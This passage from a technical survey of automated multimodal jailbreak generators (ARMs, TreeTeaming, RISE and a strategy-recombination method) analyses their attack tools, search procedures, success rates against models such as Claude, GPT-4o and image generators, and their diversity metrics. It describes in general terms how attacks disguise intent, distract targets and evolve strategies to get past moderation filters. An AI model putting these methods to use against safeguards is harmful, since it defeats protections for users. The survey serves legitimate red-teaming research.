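ARMs, presented by Chen and colleagues at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, gives GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, a library of 17 attack tools and a memory of past attempts. The model chooses and combines the tools without further training, whereas MAMJ and VERA-V train an attacker to write its own attacks. Variety in the attacks can therefore come from the people who built the tools or from the agent that combines them.

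The design of ARMs grew out of text-only work. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) described an agent with a library of text attacks and a record of which combinations succeeded. Three of the ARMs researchers worked on that paper. A later system, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), uses a similar library against AI agents and judges success by checking what changed in the agent's environment.

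### Choosing and chaining tools

Chen and colleagues designed 11 of the tools and adapted the other six from published attacks. They sort them into five families. Six tools hide the purpose of a request by giving it an innocent-looking visual setting, and two move the request from the text into the picture. Three build up to the request over several messages. Three exploit the way the target reasons about text and images together, and the last three distort or rearrange the input. Every tool uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI models and outside software, so a tester can add a tool without changing the agent.

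On each turn, the agent calls a tool, sends an attempt to the target, or stops. After an attempt, it receives the target's response and the judge's score and reasons. It has 30 turns per attack goal, including tool calls. The first turn must be a tool call, so the earliest possible success is on turn 2.

With the crossword assistant, for example, the agent might have one tool draw the puzzle as part of a longer document. If the assistant gave only a hint, the agent could have a second tool alter that picture, or keep the picture and get new text from another tool. Chen and colleagues observed both kinds of combination but don't report how often each occurred. The agent is also instructed not to stop until it has tried every tool and setting.

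### From a written rule to test cases

ARMs can start from a specific harmful request or from a written rule. For example, a clause in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. ARMs uses a short paraphrase of this ban to define a risk. A language model writes requests that would break the rule, and a filter keeps a varied selection. In one resulting case, a supposed developer asks how to make hidden cues harder to detect. Each request becomes an attack goal, and the judge's instructions include the rule.

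Chen and colleagues generated five requests for each of 13 EU AI Act categories. They did the same for 10 kinds of software flaw listed by the security foundation OWASP and 16 risks from a report by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Zhou and colleagues had already generated text-only test cases from the names of 314 risk categories.

A high success rate on the EU set does not mean that the target breaks the Act. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 bans selling or using certain systems, and that whether it applies must be assessed case by case. A chatbot that gives advice on hidden cues is not necessarily a banned system. The 13 categories also mix prohibited practices with ones the Act treats as high-risk.

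### What the memory stores

The memory is a grid with one axis for the risk category and one for the strategy, meaning the tool that contributed most to the attack. When the agent finishes a goal, the system stores a record of the actions, the scores and the agent's reflections in the matching cell. If the cell already holds a record, the system keeps the one with the higher judge score, as in MAP-Elites.

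Unlike Rainbow Teaming, which chooses the cell first, ARMs identifies it only after the attack, so nothing steers the agent towards empty cells. Its main test uses 60 requests in six categories from StrongReject, a public benchmark. The grid for that test has 102 cells, so if each request leaves one record, at least 42 cells stay empty. The grid does prevent a single tool from filling the memory, because each tool can occupy only one cell per category, however often it succeeds.

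For a new goal, the system retrieves the three records with the highest value of

score = cos(category, stored category) + 1.2 · cos(goal, stored goal)

where cos is the cosine similarity between embeddings. A record from the same category (similarity 1.0) with a rather different goal (0.3) scores 1.36. A record from a related category (0.6) with a closer goal (0.7) scores 1.44, so it ranks higher. Records from one category always feature different main tools, because each has its own cell. Records from three different categories could all feature the same tool.

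### How soon exploration ends

An agent that always repeats what worked may miss something better, while one that always experiments gains nothing from experience. A common compromise, called ε-greedy, is to ignore experience with probability ε and use it otherwise. ARMs lowers this probability as it works through its list of goals. For goal number i,

ε_i = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · exp(−λ(i − 1))

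The published settings are ε_max = 1, ε_min = 0.1 and λ = 1. The table shows the chance that the agent ignores its memory under these settings and with two other values of λ that Chen and colleagues tried.

| Goal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 (published) | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

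With the published settings, the agent ignores its memory on about two of the first five goals and about one in ten after that. Chen and colleagues intend this schedule to make the agent explore the grid broadly before it relies on memory, but the frequent exploration ends when the grid can contain only a few records so far. Exploration is also weaker than in the usual ε-greedy method, which picks an option at random. In ARMs, GPT-4o chooses without seeing past examples, so it may still favour the same tools.

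Under the paper's formula, exploration decays faster with λ = 2 than with λ = 1, although the paper calls λ = 2 slow decay. Performance was worse with λ = 2, which suggests that ending exploration even sooner is harmful, the opposite of what the paper's wording implies.

A slower schedule gave mixed results. In a test against GPT-4o, lowering ε linearly from 1 to 0 reduced attack success on a StrongReject subset from 100 to 90.6 per cent but raised it on an EU AI Act subset from 84.6 to 88.5 per cent. The EU percentages are consistent with a subset of 26 cases, which would make the gain one extra success. All these tests measured only attack success, not mode collapse, which the schedule is mainly meant to prevent.

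### Success rates

The strongest earlier attack in the comparison was *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a text-only system. One model planned conversations with different personas and settings, and another carried them out, with a rewriting step whenever the judge's score fell. The table compares X-Teaming with ARMs. The StrongReject figures are average judge scores, and the EU figures are the share of cases with the top score.

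| Target | StrongReject, X-Teaming | StrongReject, ARMs | EU AI Act, X-Teaming | EU AI Act, ARMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2% | 79.8% | 15.6% | 72.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.1% | 95.2% | 49.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7% | 93.3% | 40.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 93.1% | 49.2% | 76.9% |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.7% | 98.5% | 50.8% | 87.7% |

The paper probably swaps two of X-Teaming's results against Claude 4 Sonnet, which it reports as 40.0 per cent on the EU set and 13.8 per cent on the OWASP set. The OWASP set has 50 cases, and no whole number out of 50 gives 13.8 per cent, but 9 out of the 65 EU cases does. If the results were swapped, ARMs' lead on the EU set is even larger than reported.

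X-Teaming's 72.1 per cent is unlikely to be the method's limit. Chen and colleagues changed its attacker model and otherwise kept its default settings. Rahman and colleagues reported 96.2 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 50 plans per goal and longer conversations, but they used HarmBench, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Rainbow Teaming came closer to ARMs on the EU set. With the same limit of 30 judged responses per goal, it succeeded against GPT-4o 67.7 per cent of the time, with six fewer successes than ARMs. On StrongReject it scored 63.5 per cent, about 30 points below ARMs.

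ARMs' success rate varied by type of risk. Its weakest EU category was system security, where it succeeded on two of five cases against Claude 3.7, one against Claude 4 Sonnet and none against Claude 3.5. Each category had only five cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Turns and queries

ARMs achieves much of its success in the early turns. On StrongReject, its score against Claude 3.7 was 25 per cent by turn 2, passed 80 per cent by turn 10 and ended at 95 per cent. Attacks on Claude 3.5 took longer, averaging about 20 turns per goal, and the score rose from 14 to 80 per cent. On the EU set, the success rate against Claude 3.7 rose from 46 per cent at turn 2 to 74 per cent at turn 10 and 82 per cent at turn 30.

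Turns include tool calls, so Chen and colleagues also counted queries to the target. This test used StrongReject with GPT-4o as the target.

| Queries | ARMs | X-Teaming | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 73.8% | 68.1% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 80.4% | 38.1% |

The paper describes ARMs as roughly twice as successful as X-Teaming on the first query, but its figures are 36.9 per cent for ARMs and 31.5 per cent for X-Teaming. ARMs had a clear lead at two queries, fell slightly behind at four and was about one point ahead at five. These figures are for GPT-4o, the target on which the two systems' final StrongReject scores were closest. The gap might have been much larger on Claude 3.5.

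### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system and repeated the StrongReject test against Claude 3.7.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95.2% |
| Agent cannot see the pictures it sends | 92.1% |
| No memory (zero records retrieved) | 89.4% |
| Text-only tools | 88.5% |
| No memory (λ = 0) | 86.0% |
| Seven records retrieved instead of three | 85.6% |
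| No written reasoning | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, a text-only model, as the agent | 80.6% |

Retrieving zero records and setting λ to 0 should have the same effect, because in both cases the agent never uses its memory. The results still differ by 3.4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The 3.1-point loss from hiding the pictures could therefore be chance. Memory probably helps by 6 to 9 points, though retrieving too many records did no better than retrieving none.

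Reasoning matters more, as the agent lost 12.3 points without instructions to reason before acting. The choice of agent model also matters. Against GPT-4o on the EU set, the success rate was 92.3 per cent with Claude 3.7 as the agent and 76.9 per cent with GPT-4o as the agent.

Limiting the agent to text-only tools lowered its score by 6.7 points on StrongReject and 8.4 on the EU set. Chen and colleagues conclude that the multimodal tools trigger failures that text cannot. That is plausible, but the drop could also come from the agent having fewer attacks to try. Even with text alone, ARMs scored 16 points higher than X-Teaming against Claude 3.7, so images explain only part of its lead.

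ARMs can also reuse its memories against other models, with mixed results. When it started with records from attacks on Claude 3.7, its StrongReject score against GPT-4o fell from 93.1 to 86.9 per cent, but its EU rate rose from 76.9 to 81.5 per cent, a gain of three cases.

### The tool library and the agent

To test whether ARMs does more than pick the right tool, Chen and colleagues tried every tool on every StrongReject goal against Claude 3.7, without refinement, and kept the best score for each goal. This gave 84.0 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent for the best single tool and 95.2 per cent for ARMs. The tools could therefore achieve most of ARMs' success without refinement if the right one were chosen for each goal.

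The agent made progress on some goals where every individual tool failed. Every tool scored zero on five of the 60 goals. If ARMs had also scored zero on all five, its average could not have exceeded 91.7 per cent. Its actual average was high enough that it must have made progress on at least three of them. Combining tools may explain this, but so may repeated attempts and the judge's feedback, which the single-tool test lacked. A fairer comparison would let the agent refine its attacks with one tool at a time.

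There is no such comparison for diversity. Chen and colleagues measured it with the usual CLIP score, using the StrongReject attacks on Claude 3.7. ARMs scored 0.423 and X-Teaming 0.216, but the ARMs embeddings combine text and pictures, while the X-Teaming embeddings cover only text. If text and pictures carry equal weight, ARMs' score is the average of its text diversity and its picture diversity. Its text could then be no more varied than X-Teaming's if its pictures scored 0.63.

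The other two scores show how easily pictures can raise this measure. FigStep sends the same text every time with a picture in a fixed layout, yet it scored 0.205, nearly as much as X-Teaming's free-form conversations. Its score must come from the words in its pictures, which change with the goal. SI-Attack, which shuffles the text and pictures that FigStep produces, scored 0.294. The tools in ARMs produce pictures that look very different, so an agent that chose a tool at random for each goal might also score well. Testing such an agent would show how much of ARMs' 0.423 comes from the library alone.

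Work on text attacks suggests that random choice may score high on diversity. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues describe an earlier approach that combines human-written requests and tactics at random. They say it finds diverse attacks but is less effective because of the randomness. Their own method learns which combinations to use and is rewarded for both effectiveness and diversity. ARMs doesn't reward diversity, so its agent has little incentive to use the whole library.

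The agent favours some tools heavily. Chen and colleagues used ARMs to build a dataset of 30,000 successful attacks for safety tuning, and labelled each with a strategy. Four of the 17 strategies account for 67 per cent of the attacks, and the three rarest for 0.2 per cent. By the effective-number measure used earlier for text attackers, this is as varied as an even spread over about nine strategies. The tool that did best on its own against Claude 3.7 accounts for only 2 per cent of the attacks. These counts reflect the agent's habits imperfectly, because the researchers filtered the dataset for variety and a single label can't show when an attack combined several tools.

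Agents can also add attacks to a library. Zhou and colleagues started theirs with four human-made attacks, and a second agent read recent research papers and added eight more, some adapted from published methods and some new. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the human-made attacks alone succeeded 75 per cent of the time, the agent's additions alone 78 per cent, and the full library 82 per cent.

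## TreeTeaming and RISE: generators that devise their own strategies

In TreeTeaming and RISE, a language model writes attack strategies in plain language, and a search procedure tests them and revises the promising ones. Neither system has a library of human-built attacks like the one ARMs gives its agent. TreeTeaming attacks models that read images, and RISE attacks models that produce them.

### How TreeTeaming grows its tree

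TreeTeaming, which Li and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, arranges strategies in a tree. The root is the aim of getting unsafe content from the target. The next level holds categories, such as impersonating an authority, and each category holds concrete strategies that the system can turn into test cases. A language model called the orchestrator starts the tree from a single worked example, writing one to three categories and three to six strategies in total.

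The system tries each strategy on 50 randomly chosen questions and records its success rate. After that, it makes one change per round. It refines the most successful strategy that beats a threshold and has been refined fewer than two times. If none qualifies, the orchestrator reads the whole tree and writes a new strategy that should differ from the rest, either in an existing category or in a new one.

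The threshold falls as the tree grows:

τ = max{ 0.4 · (1 − N/15), 0.1 }

Here N is the number of strategies generated so far, and 15 is the maximum. After six strategies, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. After twelve, the first expression gives 0.08, so the floor of 0.1 applies.

Suppose the tree has six strategies. The best succeeds 50 per cent of the time but has already had two refinements, the maximum. The second succeeds 30 per cent of the time and has had one, and the third succeeds 20 per cent of the time and has had none. The system refines the second. If that doesn't help, the second has also reached the maximum and the third is below the 24 per cent threshold for refinement, so the orchestrator writes a seventh strategy. If the seventh fails, the threshold drops to 21.3 per cent, which the third still doesn't meet. If an eighth also fails, the threshold drops to 18.7 per cent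 and the system refines the third.

These decisions rest on little data. For a strategy with a true success rate of 24 per cent, the rate measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so whether the system refines the strategy often depends on luck. The refined version replaces the old one, apparently even if it does worse. Raising the starting threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the final success rate against Google's Gemma 3 only from 92.0 to 89.6 per cent.

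### From a strategy to a test case

A second language model, the actuator, turns a strategy into a picture and a text. For each question, it plans a sequence of calls to 11 image tools, which can rotate, recolour, join, generate or edit pictures. Before each call, the system checks that the step is possible, for example that there are two pictures to join.

The finished case may have drifted from the strategy, which would make its success or failure a misleading measure of that strategy. A small VLM therefore compares each case with the strategy's description and rejects those that don't match. With this check, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 78.8 to 87.6 per cent. Cases the checker would have rejected succeeded only 14.6 per cent of the time.

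Li and colleagues had a person review 200 cases. The checker had passed 185, and the reviewer agreed on 170 of those. It had rejected the other 15, and the reviewer agreed on 12. The checker therefore kept 170 of the 173 valid cases but caught only 12 of the 27 that had drifted. Some of the success rates that guide the search must still include cases that belong to no strategy in the tree.

When an attempt fails, a language model classifies the reason and the actuator revises the case accordingly, much as in TRUST-VLM. TreeTeaming also finds the most common reason for failure across all of a strategy's cases, which the orchestrator uses to refine the strategy itself.

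### What the success rates count

Li and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions from SafeBench against 12 models. The average ASR was 89.48 per cent. It was 87.6 per cent against GPT-4o and 61.6 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant target.

TreeTeaming had the highest success rate on every target except GPT-4o, where a hand-made attack called MML reached 97.8 per cent. MML depends on the target undoing a change to the picture, which GPT-4o can do but LLaVA-1.5 can't. MML never succeeded against LLaVA-1.5, while TreeTeaming succeeded on every question because it can drop strategies that a target is too weak to follow. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TreeTeaming's rate was only slightly higher than MML's 60.4 per cent.

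TreeTeaming ends a run with up to 15 strategies, and the paper's definition of ASR doesn't make clear whether the headline rate describes the best of them or all of them together. Each SafeBench category has 50 questions, and every category rate for every target is an even whole-number percentage, as a count of questions out of 50 would give. An average over the test cases of 15 strategies would almost never produce that pattern, so the headline rate is almost certainly not such an average.

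The remaining possibilities are the share of questions on which the best single strategy succeeded and the share on which at least one strategy did. The difference is large, because the second allows up to 90 attempts per question (15 strategies, each with a first try and five revisions). Li and colleagues compare TreeTeaming with TRUST-VLM at five refinements each on most targets, which is an even match only if the rate is for a single strategy. On a second benchmark, they report 99.5 per cent for Gemma 3 in a category with 44 questions, but 43 successes would be 97.7 per cent and 44 would be 100. The rates on that benchmark must measure something other than the share of questions, so the headline figure remains ambiguous.

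### What the tree and its strategies add

To test the value of the tree, Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat list of strategies. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 87.6 to 71.8 per cent, and the strategies became less varied. Without categories, the orchestrator tended to propose small variations on existing strategies. The success rate fell much less on easier targets, by 4.2 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 1.6 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

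The strategies also work on models other than the one they came from, provided that the actuator builds new cases from them.

| Source of the attacks used on GPT-4o | Reusing finished cases | Reusing strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 18.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Part of that gain must come from feedback, since the actuator could revise each new case after seeing GPT-4o's response, while the finished cases did not change. The table also suggests that searching on GPT-4o itself added only about 5 or 6 points compared with using strategies from a much weaker model.

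Carrying out a strategy well seems to matter more than inventing a good one. When Li and colleagues used a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, as the orchestrator, the success rate against the largest Qwen target rose from 76.4 to 80.6 per cent. When they used it as the actuator instead, the rate rose to 85.2 per cent. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each change shifted the rate by less than one percentage point.

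### Comparing its variety with published attacks

On the usual diversity scores, TreeTeaming's images were more varied than TRUST-VLM's (0.641 versus 0.50) and its texts slightly less so (0.83 versus 0.88). Li and colleagues also measured how varied the strategies themselves were. They turned each strategy's name and text into a CLIP embedding and compared it with all the others. They did the same with descriptions of 15 published methods, including FigStep, MML, HADES and TRUST-VLM, for comparison.

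With 15 strategies on each side, the average distance was 0.263 for the published methods and 0.275 for the strategies that TreeTeaming found against GPT-4o. TreeTeaming's largest lead across three targets was 7.2 per cent. A second score, which measures how evenly the strategies spread out, was 2.694 for the published methods and 2.705 for TreeTeaming. With five strategies on each side, the published methods had the larger average distance, 0.215 compared with 0.205.

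Li and colleagues conclude that their strategies are more diverse than the known techniques combined. The margin is small, and the published collection is fairly easy to beat on diversity because several of its methods are related. MML and SI-Attack, for instance, both alter the pictures that FigStep produces. The scores also compare descriptions of the attacks, so a model that described similar attacks in more colourful language would score higher.

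### RISE: evolving strategies against image generators

Companies add filters to their commercial image generators. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that block written requests before generation begins, others that check any pictures the user supplies, and a check of the finished image. An attack has to pass all of these and still produce a forbidden picture. Few attempts succeed, so an attack generator that learns from its successes has very few examples to learn from.

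In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) showed how badly this affects attackers that rely on training. They put an OpenAI moderation filter around an image generator on their own servers and varied its strictness. One method got 51 violating pictures to train on from 1,444 attempts with a lenient filter, but only three from 1,550 attempts with a strict one. They also trained Hong and colleagues' novelty-rewarded attacker behind the lenient filter, where it succeeded 13.0 per cent of the time. It never succeeded behind the strict filter.

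In RISE (Red-teaming via Iterative Strategy Evolution), a strategy is a set of instructions for turning a short scene description, called a scenario, into prompts. One language model, a public version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed, both revises the strategies and writes the prompts. Each strategy produces many prompts, and the target draws three pictures for each prompt, so one chance success among the pictures can show that a strategy is worth developing.

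The search runs 16 separate populations of strategies, called islands. To choose a strategy for revision, it gives each one the weight

w = σ(10 · (F − median F)) · 1/(1 + n)

where F is the strategy's fitness, n is how often the search has already chosen it, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A strategy with fitness 0.2 above the median has a weight of 0.88 at first. After three revisions its weight is 0.22, and an untried strategy of merely median fitness, with a weight of 0.50, becomes the likelier choice.

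The model revises the chosen strategy after reading that strategy's recent prompts, their scores and the judge's reasons. The new version is discarded if it scores more than 0.05 below its parent in a quick trial. Every ten steps, each island sends a strategy other than its best to another island, so that the leading idea doesn't spread everywhere. Every seven steps, the model updates a shared set of notes on what has worked.

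Fitness is the average of a strategy's three best prompt scores. Suppose one strategy has three prompts that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and twelve that score zero, while another has fifteen that all score 0.3. The plain averages are 0.16 and 0.30, but the fitnesses are 0.8 and 0.3, so the search favours the strategy that occasionally succeeds. In small tests with the strict filter, a version that averaged the five best scores succeeded 2.87 per cent of the time, compared with 0.92 per cent for one that averaged every score. Without exchange between islands, the rate fell to 0.56 per cent.

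After 2,500 pictures, the search stops and the system freezes the five fittest strategies. It then uses these for another 1,500 pictures, following a standard rule that favours whichever strategy is scoring best but keeps testing the others. It also writes new scenarios as it goes, based on earlier ones that scored high and low.

### A judge adjusted to human ratings

Members of the research team rated about 1,300 pictures as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues used these ratings to choose a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a score above which a picture counts as a violation. During trial runs, they also rewrote the judge's instructions whenever they found the search exploiting a loophole. They kept the instructions fixed after that.

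Even so, people confirmed nudity in only about two thirds of the DALL·E 3 pictures that the judge flagged for it in this exercise, so the main results for nudity count only pictures that people rated explicit. By that standard, three earlier methods that had scored 92 to 100 per cent on less protected models scored zero on DALL·E 3.

### Results on older and newer image models

The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of three pictures broke the rules. People checked the nudity figures and the DALL·E 3 figure for self-injury. The other figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the judge's rate by the share of its verdicts that people confirmed in a sample. For example, the judge's rate for self-injury on Google's Nano Banana 2 was 50.5 per cent, and people confirmed 93 per cent of the verdicts they checked, which gives 47.0 per cent.

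| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (final five strategies) | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

For nudity, the final stage roughly doubled the evolutionary search's rates of 5.2, 5.7 and 1.5 per cent. On a fourth service, Leonardo.ai, the search alone reached 40.1 per cent. These rates aren't directly comparable with TreeTeaming's higher ones, because they are shares of all prompts, while TreeTeaming's are shares of goals after repeated refinement. The final stage tries about 500 prompts per target, so its 3.3 per cent rate on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 means about 16 working attacks.

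DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, and the other two models in the table from 2026. Summarising the research in October for the Swiss news site watson, Kern (2026) wrote in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models are reportedly even more prone to producing forbidden nude images. The paper's own nudity figures show the reverse, with GPT-Image-2 the most resistant of the three, so Kern may be referring to tests beyond the paper. The newer models did much worse than DALL·E 3 on self-injury and graphic violence. But in those two categories Kharlapenko and colleagues switched the prompt writer from Qwen3-32B to GPT-4.1, because Qwen3-32B had found too few violations on DALL·E 3, so the comparison reflects a change of attacker as well as a change of target.

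Kharlapenko and colleagues state that they coordinate with the affected companies before publication. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI says it kept the foundations of its earlier safety system and added safeguards for risks that come with more capable models. That reason is general, so the added safeguards are not evidence of a response to RISE.

### Recombining the parts of known attacks

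Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, combine existing strategies instead of inventing new ones. They used language models to break published attacks down into 30 basic strategies, 15 for text and 15 for images. Each set has three groups of five, one for changing the layout of the information, one for disguising the intent, and one for altering characters or pixels. For each question, a language model picks one strategy from each of the six groups, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Other models then write the text and draw the picture.

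With up to ten queries per question, the method succeeded on an average of 95.48 per cent of 350 SafeBench questions across five models. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 97.7 per cent and needed fewer than two queries on average. With the same limit, IDEATOR succeeded on 64.6 per cent.

The images contributed less than the design suggests. On 50 questions put to GPT-5, the text strategies alone succeeded 94 per cent of the time and the image strategies alone 24 per cent. Together they succeeded on all 50, three more than text alone.

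Zhao and colleagues list TreeTeaming as a baseline, but their main results contain no figures for it. The separate results are hard to compare because the targets and judges differ and Zhao and colleagues left out SafeBench's legal, financial and health advice categories. On the other seven categories, TreeTeaming's success rate against GPT-4o averaged 90.9 per cent. Recombining published ideas can evidently succeed about as often as devising strategies, so TreeTeaming's high success rate is not evidence that its strategies are new.

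### Whether a devised strategy is new

An attack that a language model proposes may have appeared in the model's training data, since jailbreaks and discussions of them are widely published online. One of TreeTeaming's example categories, impersonating an authority, closely matches a basic strategy that Zhao and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper on jailbreak prompts. That paper could easily have been in the training data of TreeTeaming's orchestrator, Qwen2.5-72B, which came out in 2024.

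Li and colleagues noticed that several successful strategies distract the target with something harmless, and this pattern is the best candidate for a discovery by the orchestrator. When they added a distraction to FigStep's pictures, FigStep's success rate rose from 3.4 to 87.5 per cent on GPT-4o and from 0 to 51.5 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But CS-DJ, one of the 15 published methods in the diversity comparison, also works by distraction. CS-DJ appeared in 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5-72B, so the orchestrator probably didn't learn the idea from that paper. It may have worked it out independently or adapted it from older writing about text attacks.

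The diversity scores can't show whether TreeTeaming's strategies are new, because they measure how far the strategies are from one another. Fifteen strategies copied from published attacks would also score well if they differed enough from one another. Researchers could test novelty by measuring how far each strategy is from the nearest published one, or by asking experts to match strategies to known attacks without telling them which system produced each strategy.

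RISE offers more direct evidence about where the ideas come from. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the judging criteria and a few scenarios as the only human input, but their instructions to the strategy-writing model also explain how the filters work and suggest several kinds of indirect language to explore. When they removed those suggestions and started the search from a one-line instruction, the success rate behind the strict filter fell from 3.67 to 0.3 per cent. This was a single run of 2,500 pictures, and a longer search might have recovered. Still, RISE seems better at developing a line of attack than at finding one without human hints.

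The search moved well away from its starting material. Prompts that RISE wrote for the same scenario had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.81 for RPG-RT, a trained attacker whose successful prompts mostly rearranged pieces of human-written ones. Evolving individual prompts instead of strategies cut the success rate to 0.9 per cent and roughly halved the variety of wording. Outsiders cannot easily judge how new the strategies are, because Kharlapenko and colleagues are withholding them to prevent misuse.

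An old idea in a new form can still be useful to a developer. Most of the finished cases that TreeTeaming produced on DeepSeek-VL failed on GPT-4o, but new cases built from the same strategies succeeded more than four times as often. Novelty matters more to a developer who has already trained a model against the published attacks and wants to know what else might work. A quick first test of novelty would be to ask the orchestrator for 15 strategies at once, without feedback from any target, and count how many of the tree's strategies are on that list.

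## What the generators share, and how success trades against diversity and coverage

All the generators described so far score the target's responses and use the scores to choose later attacks. They differ in what they change in response to the scores, and in whether anything in the system favours variety. The first three rows of this table are text-only methods from Hong and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues.

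| Generator | What it learns | Feedback | Source of variety | Measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty reward | Attacker's weights | Classifier's score | Penalty for resembling past prompts, entropy bonus | Self-BLEU, embedding distance |
| Per-goal rewards | Attacker's weights | Judge's answer for each goal, moderation score | Varied goals, reward for differing from earlier attempts | Embedding distance, with and without subject matter |
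| GFlowNet with refit | Attacker's weights | Judge's score | Sampling in proportion to reward | Embedding distance |
| Rainbow Teaming | Archive of attacks | Comparison of two responses | Grid cells, similarity filter | Self-BLEU |
| RedDiffuser | Image description, then image generator's weights | Toxicity scores, match to description | Varied descriptions | None |
| MAMJ | Instructions, then writer's weights | Judge's score, critic's explanations | Archive of instructions during the search | None |
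| VERA-V | Attacker's weights, separately for each behaviour | Judge's score | Entropy term in the objective | Self-BLEU |
| ARMs | Memory of past attacks | Judge's score and reasons | 17 tools, grid memory | CLIP distance over text and pictures |
| TreeTeaming | Strategy text | Success rate, reasons for failure | Tree of categories, request for new strategies | Text and image scores, distance between strategies |
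| RISE | Strategy text | Judge's score and reasons | Separate populations of strategies | Similarity of prompts for one scenario |

The multimodal systems cannot be ranked by diversity because, as the last column shows, they either measure different things or don't measure diversity at all. But one formula can describe most of the systems that train an attacker's weights.

### The common objective

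Let π be the attacker, π₀ the model it started as, and r(x) the reward for attack x. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible attacker is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each attack keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

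The proof takes two steps. The KL divergence is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x), so the objective equals

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β ]

By the definition of π\*, log π₀(x) + r(x)/β is the same as log π\*(x) + log Z. Substituting this gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the attacker. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so J reaches its maximum there. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

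The value of β controls how the ideal attacker trades success against variety. The second column of this table gives the ideal attacker's success rate when 1% of the untrained attacker's prompts succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a graded reward, the third column shows how strongly the ideal attacker prefers a prompt that scores 0.95 to an equally common one that scores 0.90.

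| β | Success rate | Preference for 0.95 over 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | 22,000 to 1 |

Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.1 greatly raises attack success and only slightly reduces variety among the attacks that work. Lowering it further adds almost no success, and the attacker stops generating good attacks in favor of marginally better ones.

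Training on success alone is the case β = 0, where the ideal attacker uses only the highest-scoring attack, or several if they tie for the top score. Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration or a more accurate judge would not prevent this collapse, because it is the correct solution to the problem as set. When attacks tie, the attacker scores the same however it divides its attempts among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in practice, trained models often settle on a few of many equally rewarded options.

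### Variational inference and GFlowNets

VERA-V's variational inference aims at the same kind of distribution, with the logarithm of the judge's score as the reward. The factor exp(r/β) then becomes the score raised to the power 1/β, and VERA-V's weight of 0.4 serves as β, giving the power of 2.5 in the earlier example. With this reward, the ideal attacker gives no weight to a prompt that always fails, whereas with the plain score and the same β it would give that prompt about a twelfth of the weight of one that always succeeds. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof above is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference.

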